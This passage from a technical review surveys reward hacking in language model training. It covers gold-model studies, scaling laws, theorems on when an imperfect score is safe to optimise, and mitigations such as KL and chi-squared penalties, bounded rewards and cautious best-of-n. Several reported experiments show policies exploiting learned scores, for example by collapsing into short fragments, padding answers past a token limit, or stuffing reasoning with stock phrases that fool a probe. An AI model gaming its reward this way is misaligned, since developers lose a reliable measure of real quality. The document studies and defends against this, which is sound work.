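Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ worked for every model size, and only $b$ fell as the models grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons lowered the test loss more than repeated ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the average across model sizes was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same ones, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss were equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data.

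Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner.

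Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to over-optimise. A divergence limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither score, or change its behaviour a lot with a small shift. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

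The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at that divergence. It only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping training early would, so developers who use a penalty still have to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

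They also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, cover a distance of $d/k$ each. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up, the total gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The gain from $k$ rounds over a single round is $b\,d\log k$, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth combined. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

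### Why random error alone cannot cause a decline

Regressional Goodhart, in which the score is the true value plus random error, accounts for only part of these curves. Let the true value $X$ be normally distributed and let the score be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $Z$ is a normally distributed error independent of $X$. The covariance of $X$ with $\hat{X}$ is $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, and the variance of $\hat{X}$ is $\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $X$ from $\hat{X}$. What this prediction leaves over is uncorrelated with $\hat{X}$, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so no other prediction can do better. Hence

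$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With random error, expected true value rises by only a fixed fraction of any gain in the score. That fraction is positive however large the error is, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

The same assumptions explain why $d$, the square root of the divergence, is a natural scale. If a policy tilts towards a normally distributed score with standard deviation $s$, the mean score rises by $s^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $s^2/2\beta^2$. The score therefore gains $s\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. The true value gains $\rho\tau\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, where $\tau$ is its standard deviation and $\rho$ is its correlation with the score. Both gains are linear in $d$, and random error only reduces the slope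 of the second, so a gold score that bends downwards indicates some other fault.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the equivalent result for best-of-n. Selecting with a score that has correlation $\rho$ with the truth yields a fraction $\rho$ of the gain a perfect score would yield from the same number of samples. In their simulation with $\rho = 0.5$ and 4,096 samples, the fraction was 50.2%. Making up the lost half can take far more than twice as many samples. At this correlation, matching a perfect score's best of 16 takes roughly 3,000 samples.

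A decline occurs only when errors break these assumptions. Heavy-tailed errors can cause one, as can errors like those in Gans's example, where the highest-scoring outputs are systematically overrated. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy leaves the range of answers the reward model was trained on, but this is an interpretation because they did not vary the cause. They expected causal Goodhart to look like random error in their data, with the score rising faster than the truth, as in the substance-and-length example.

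### Newer gold-model studies

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true value obeys

$$\text{gain} \le \tau\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\text{KL}},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits the prompt. The first limit is the straight line in $d$ again. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. Divergence beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ therefore buys nothing. On this account, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

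To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. More data therefore helps this model very little, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The fit was nearly as good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

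The exact form of the law is less certain. For the smallest model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. The theory also assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside it, whereas real reward models generalise to new answers. The bound flattens at high divergence, so it limits the peak but does not predict the fall after it.

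In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that give their verdicts in words, on the task of writing stories. A gold model with 32 billion parameters labelled data for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when each judge was used to train a policy, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as measured by the gold model. The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points against 60. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

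Higher accuracy also did not lead to a better policy when a single judge was trained for longer. After 250 training steps, a reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time. After 300 steps, it agreed 82.3% of the time but trained a worse policy. These results extend Tien and colleagues' finding from simulated robots to language models.

With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked at about step 460, near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may therefore find a score's weaknesses sooner, despite the 2022 findings of Gao and colleagues, though Raychev and colleagues measured training steps and Gao and colleagues measured divergence. With a judge that answered without reasoning first, weakening the KL penalty fifty-fold raised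 the peak gold rating from about 380 to over 1,100. In those runs, the stronger penalty limited the policy's improvement long before overoptimisation was a danger.

### The gold model is also a learned score

The gold-model method has become a standard tool, and researchers have also used it to test the hardening method Adv-RM. Its weakness is that the gold model is also a reward model and makes errors. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also worry that reward models tend to make similar mistakes. If so, a policy could exploit an error that the small model and the gold model share, and the gold score would rise even though the policy had not improved.

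One of their examples shows that a gold model can be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model picked the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 samples, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the correct one.

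The problem gets worse as the policy moves away from the gold model's training data. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes for human-written stories, and it predicted 79% of held-out votes. That figure does not measure how well it judges stories from an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. They also had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. In only 42 pairs did it prefer the story from the policy trained by the judge that answers at once. The gold model's ratings, read on the usual Elo scale, imply that this policy should have won about three times in four.

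### Checking the score against a program

Exact checks avoid this problem, but they limit the experiment to tasks that have them. Reddy M and Karmakar used a small programming task in which each candidate program combines a few arithmetic operations. A program's true value is the share of eight test cases it gets right when run. They compared best-of-n selection by this check with selection by a learned score based only on the operations in each program and how often they occurred in sequence. With one sample, the true value was 0.079 under both methods. Under selection by execution, it rose steadily to 0.831 with 2,048 samples. Under selection by the learned score, it peaked at around 512 samples and then fell to 0.104, although the learned score kept rising.

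A larger version, with about 10 billion possible programs and success criteria fixed in advance, did not reproduce the collapse. With the simple learned score, true value was 0.191 at 256 samples and 0.184 at 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. With a stronger learned score, true value rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357. Both scores still fell further behind execution as the number of samples grew. At 4,096 samples, the simple score achieved 32% of the true value that execution found among the same candidates, and the stronger one achieved 59%. Overoptimisation in the strict sense is therefore not inevitable at a given amount of search, but a learned score misses a growing share of the true value that the search could provide.

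Reddy M and Karmakar also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, with four different rewards. The first was a simple reward model that stayed fixed. The second and third used the same reward model, but every 25 steps it received new labels for a tenth of the policy's recent programs. These labels came from a language model's judgement in one case and from running the tests in the other. The fourth reward was the test result.

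| Reward | Final score | Final test result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Updated with a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test result | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The policy with the fixed reward model reached a test result of 0.617 before it collapsed into fragments about 17 tokens long. The reward model may not explain all of that fall, because the policy trained directly on test results also dropped, from 0.687 to 0.460. Comparing the final results is safer, and those differences are large, but they come from a single run of each kind.

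### A good selector that made a bad reward

A score can work well for choosing among answers and still fail as a training reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested both uses of one score. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that solves number puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the solution is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe ranked the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

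Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the probe served as the reward instead, its score and the true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps, but by step 100 the score had risen to 0.99 and accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a weaker policy, the two diverged almost immediately.

Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure in the second run to style. They counted stock phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" in the model's reasoning. Before the probe became the reward, the number of different phrases correlated with correctness at 0.32, so the phrases were a useful signal for the probe to learn. Afterwards, every solution contained at least three kinds of stock phrase, and the correlation was 0.03. One solution used each of its four numbers once, as the rules require, but reached 84 instead of the target,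 25.

They conclude that a probe is safe so long as the policy cannot train against it. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because picking the best of 16 samples is also a much weaker search than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and they did not try picking from more than 16. The small programming task shows that selection alone can go wrong when the search is large enough. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. This only works where an exact check exists.

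### Choosing what to track

A badly chosen measure can hide the damage even when exact answers are available. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, scoring it with a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The formula kept rewarding extra words beyond the 256-token output limit, so the model filled the space and the answer at the end was cut off.

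Sahoo and Shenk tracked the true reward throughout, counting a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. They also tracked its correlation with the score over recent outputs. This correlation stayed near zero and was sometimes negative, which by the covariance rule is a warning that more optimisation will not help. The average true reward was a much weaker warning sign. The accuracy figures imply that it fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 on the test questions, because the model had been guessing at close to chance and the wrong answers disappeared along with the right ones.

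## When an imperfect score is safe to optimise

Before training a policy, developers would like to know how good a score has to be and how far the policy can move before true quality is at risk. Researchers have proved several results about this, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the score's errors and how hard the policy searches.

### Scores that never rank two policies wrongly

The strictest standard for a score is that it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. They prove that if policies can vary their probabilities freely, all unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial, meaning that either one of the rewards gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

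Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is safe to optimise as long as the robot must follow a fixed plan. Any plan that raises the score cleans at least one more counted room and gives up at most the kitchen, so the total worth never falls. The score is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 points on average but scores only 0.5, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1 point and scores 1, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

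Under both the score and the true reward, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the two are proportional, some small change to the weights raises one value and lowers the other, and a policy can make that change if its probabilities can vary freely. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal under the score, because their weights can still change in every direction. A language model's probabilities can vary freely in this sense, so for a single prompt, an informative score is unhackable only if it equals the true value up to a constant and a positive scale factor, which no learned reward model achieves.

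Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable score always exists for a finite set of policies, such as a few saved checkpoints. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the theorem, that the policies' weights must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or disagree completely. The corrected theorem shows only that some safe score exists, and the developer's own score may not be safe.

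Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts pairs of policies that training would never produce, and it treats a tiny loss the same as a disastrous one. It can therefore be used to show that a learned score can mislead, but not how likely this is or how much harm it would do.

### Scores that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a score that depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. All the attributes compete for limited resources.

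One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its score counts only the first two. The true value is the sum of all four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. The system raises the two counted attributes evenly and, once it reaches the limit, takes resources evenly from the other two. The total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when the counted attributes are at 7.07 and the others are at zero.

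According to the theorem, optimising any fixed score of this kind eventually drives true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when extra units of an attribute become less valuable or take more resources to produce. Second, some attribute the score omits must be able to fall far enough. Once the resources are used up, the score can rise only by reducing attributes it omits. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot behaved this way when its score left out the food.

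The model assumes that optimisation never stops and that the omitted attributes have no effect on the score. Real reward models usually respond at least partly to most things that matter, so a policy may lose less value. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which catastrophic scores exist even then.

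Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the agent keeps the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the score measures the value of the counted attributes correctly. In the second, people keep replacing the score with one that counts whatever matters most at the moment. Small steps then improve true value, provided the agent does not waste resources. The second remedy resembles collecting fresh labels during training. Both are hard to apply when nobody knows what the score omits.

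### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a low average error on held-out data, which is how developers usually judge it, and still produce a bad policy when optimised. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and the score is exact except for one worthless answer, which it rates at 10. If the reference policy writes this answer once in a million attempts, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, and a test on 100,000 of the policy's answers has about a 90% chance of not including it. But a policy that maximises the score will write the worthless answer every time.

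A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the bad answer's probability by at most about 22,000, so its share stays around 2% or less. With $\beta = 0.5$, its share is at least 98%. In general, an answer that the score overrates by $\Delta$ and that the reference policy writes with probability $p$ takes over when roughly

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} > \log\frac{1}{p}$$

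The average error weights each error by its probability, so it can be small even when a rare answer has a large error. Optimisation responds exponentially to an error's size, regardless of its probability. The average error can therefore guarantee a good policy only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer the policy could write. For all but very short texts, that probability is far too low for a reward model to be this accurate.

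### Errors with heavy and light tails

The danger therefore depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy.

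Their proof constructs such a policy, which behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but very rarely writes an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that writes answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that writes answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, any policy that gained 15 points would need a divergence of at least 12 nats.

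Optimising an imperfect score gives good results when its errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, the true value the policy achieves grows without bound as the penalty weakens. This extends the earlier result for normally distributed errors.

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two real reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched adversarially for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, because the sequence is so improbable, but its average score would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. Light-tailed scores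 suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for answers with true values between −1 and 1, which have a normally distributed error that averages zero. Almost all the highest scores then belong to these middling answers, so very strict selection cannot raise true value much above 1.

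Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence directly. Let the true value and the error be normally distributed with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among answers that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true value is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They assume that true value varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. But score and true value are then negatively correlated from the start, so even a simple test would reveal the fault.

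When the fraction is positive, true value keeps rising, but its correlation with the score among the selected answers falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. A developer who watches that correlation during training should therefore worry if it turns negative, but not simply because it shrinks.

They also construct an artificial case where lighter tails are worse. True value averages 1, and the worst answers tend to have the largest errors. Among answers whose error is more than ten times the minimum, the average true value is 0.01 for a fairly heavy tail and 0.0001 for a lighter one. So measuring a reward model's tail cannot establish safety unless we also know which answers have the large errors.

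### When to stop training

A developer can try to stop optimising a score before it becomes misleading. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the geometry of policies to derive a rule for when to stop.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's value under that reward is how far its point lies in that direction. If the directions of the score and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving straight along the score's direction improves both. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue straight and has to move along the face. This new direction still raises the score, but it may lower the true reward.

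Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the score, and the policy is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the score. The angle between the policy's movement and the true reward is then at most $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward is certain to improve if this sum is below 90°, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. The developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ without knowing the true reward, because it is the score gained per unit of distance divided by the most that any direction could gain. Training should stop when $\cos\varphi$ falls below 0.5 if $\theta = 30°$, or below 0.87 if $\theta = 60°$.

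Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of true rewards and scores. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of those rewards would have kept improving. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of world.

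The rule's guarantee holds only if there is a reliable limit on the angle $\theta$. For a single prompt, $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between score and true value across all possible answers, weighted equally. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish, so we would learn little about a language model from this correlation, even if we could measure it.

### Staying close to the reference policy

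In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a score a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, with each output weighted by how often the policy produces it. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a score has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes scores that did not correlate positively with the true reward in the first place, and it sets the reference policy's true reward as a clear threshold for harm.

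Their main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

which averages the ratio of the two probabilities where KL divergence averages its logarithm. Shift and rescale the true reward and the score so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the results $T$ and $P$, and their correlation $\rho$. Then for any policy that writes only answers the reference policy could write,

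$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from splitting the score into $P = \rho T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$, where $E$ is uncorrelated with the true reward $T$ and again has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of $E$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any gain in the score beyond what $E$ could contribute must come from the true reward.

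Gans's example of good, mediocre and rare bad answers, where the correlation was 0.88, shows the bound at work:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Quality guaranteed by the bound | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
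| 0.005 | 2.3 | 23 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.9 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The guaranteed quality and the actual quality peak in the same row, so a developer who knew the correlation could have stopped at the right point without measuring quality during training. Between that row and $\beta = 0.005$, where the bad answers dominate, KL divergence grows about 4-fold and chi-squared divergence about 25-fold. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, so it penalises even a large increase in the probability of a very rare answer only lightly.

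The weak point is the correlation, which must be estimated from answers whose true value is known. In this example, a sample of 100 answers has a 13% chance of containing no bad ones. In such a sample, the correlation would be 1, the penalty term would be zero, and the bound would seem to permit unlimited optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues also claim only that a policy can avoid becoming worse than the reference policy under their bound, not that it can always improve.

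### Chi-squared and KL limits in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings: language model training with a gold model as the true reward, and simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a small grid world. They did five training runs for each combination. Without a penalty, every policy earned a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, the score was average speed, and the policy's cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

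In the language model setting, optimising without a penalty reduced true reward from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Chi-squared was clearly better in the grid world, but KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the best penalty strength, which a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess. The chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which may be its more useful advantage.

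The choice of what to penalise mattered more. Developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of a policy's actions, but over many steps, small changes can lead to very different situations. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time left patients far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities produced a policy slightly worse than the reference policy, while penalising changes in how often the policy reached each situation achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the usual one offers much weaker protection for agents that take many steps.

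### Bounded and reshaped scores

Another option is to limit how much any one score can influence training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this and concluded that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first, and then level off. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

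where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer by the reference policy. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

PAR doesn't reorder answers that are compared with the same reference answer, so it corrects none of the score's mistakes, but it limits how strongly the policy exploits them. It keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer that the reference policy writes once in a million times stays at around 2% or less, however much the reward model overrates it. A weaker penalty allows a larger factor, which removes this protection.

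Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the reference policy. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons on a standard benchmark, while the PAR policy won 70.8%. Simply rescaling scores between the lowest and highest so far did nearly as well, with 67.0%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average failed completely, perhaps because the limits could rise with the scores.

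The raw-score policy had collapsed by then, so the result does not show how PAR compares with that policy's best checkpoint. Part of PAR's benefit has little to do with the reward model's errors. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards destabilise it. PAR's advantage was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. For a developer, the main gain may be more leeway in deciding when to stop training, since Fu and colleagues found that the PAR policy still did well around the point where its reward levelled off.

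Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, with two reservations. First, the limit must apply to each answer's score, because a policy can reach a limit on the average with a few enormous scores and leave everything else unchanged. Second, a limit can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

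### Cautious selection among samples

In best-of-n sampling, drawing more samples provides more good answers to choose from but also exploits errors in the score more heavily. In Gans's example, a bad answer wins whenever one appears among the samples. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, then declines, and with 19 or more it is lower than with one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable and offers HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how hard to select. In its experiments, limiting selection this way clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n.

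*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) separates the two roles. Its method, inference-time pessimism, uses the samples to imitate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. With the penalty written as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2]$, that policy is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight of an answer grows in proportion to its score, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. More samples only bring the method closer to this fixed policy.

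The linear form has a useful consequence. As long as no answer's weight reaches zero, $\lambda$ is the reference policy's average score, and the change in average true value is exactly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r^*, r)}{\beta}$$

A positive correlation on the reference policy's outputs, which a developer can estimate, is then enough to guarantee improvement. Under a KL penalty, the relevant correlation changes as the policy moves. In Gans's example, the linear policy reaches a quality of 0.88 before the weight on mediocre answers hits zero, while the exponential policy peaks at 0.86. If the penalty weakens much further, bad answers eventually dominate the linear policy's outputs too.

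*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a matching result for the common practice of training a policy on those of its own outputs that pass some test. The gain from an imperfect test equals the gain from a test of true success, multiplied by the correlation between the two tests under the starting policy and by how much more sharply the imperfect test distinguishes between actions. A strict test can therefore improve the policy more than an accurate one if its sharpness outweighs the loss in correlation.

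Cautious selection can also lower the scores of answers that the reward model is less certain about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the right form of penalty can strictly improve on best-of-n in a model where the features are normally distributed and the true reward is linear in them. But selection of any kind works only if the reference policy already gives good answers a reasonable probability, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) stresses.

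### Are the theorems too pessimistic?

Penalising distance from the reference policy can limit real improvement, because the penalty discourages much better new strategies as well as new ways of exploiting the score. In the pandemic simulation, the policy trained with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties achieved only about 21% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved.

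Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that treating every error as harmful is a mistake, because training does not jump to the policy with the highest score. In the simplest version of their model, the speed at which training promotes an answer is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Errors in scores that stay below the average are usually harmless, since training does not promote those answers anyway. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect, because the first factor is tiny.

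Some scoring errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 1% of the time, and worthless answers the rest of the time. If the score is accurate, training promotes the mediocre answer 21 times as fast as the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the score wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training promotes only the excellent one.

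They used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. Across several families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. The theory covers only a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients.

The worst-case theorems overstate the danger of a short training run with a well-chosen reference policy. In the rare-answer example, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.5$ almost always gives the overrated answer, but a real run might never sample it. This protection from rarity weakens, however, as optimisation gets stronger. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the probability below which an error is certain to be harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A developer who relies on rarity for safety therefore has to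 check again whether errors are rare enough whenever training gets longer or the search gets better.

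## Finding which surface features a score rewards

Developers can limit how hard a policy exploits a score without knowing what is wrong with it, but to correct the score they have to know which features it rewards. To find them, developers usually list features that might matter, measure how strongly each one correlates with the score, and then change them one at a time to see whether the score changes.

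### Listing features and measuring correlations

A list of candidate features usually starts with those that policies have exploited before. Wang and colleagues name verbosity, agreement with the user (sycophancy), politeness and formatting. Expressed confidence is another common candidate. A program can count some of these features. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. Agreement and confidence are harder to count, so testing for them requires specially written answers.

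The next step is to sample several answers per prompt and correlate each feature with the score separately for each prompt, because scores for different prompts can differ by arbitrary constants. If long answers come from prompts with high constants, pooling the prompts produces a correlation between length and score that is irrelevant to which answer wins. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) therefore reports within-prompt length correlations alongside best-of-n results.

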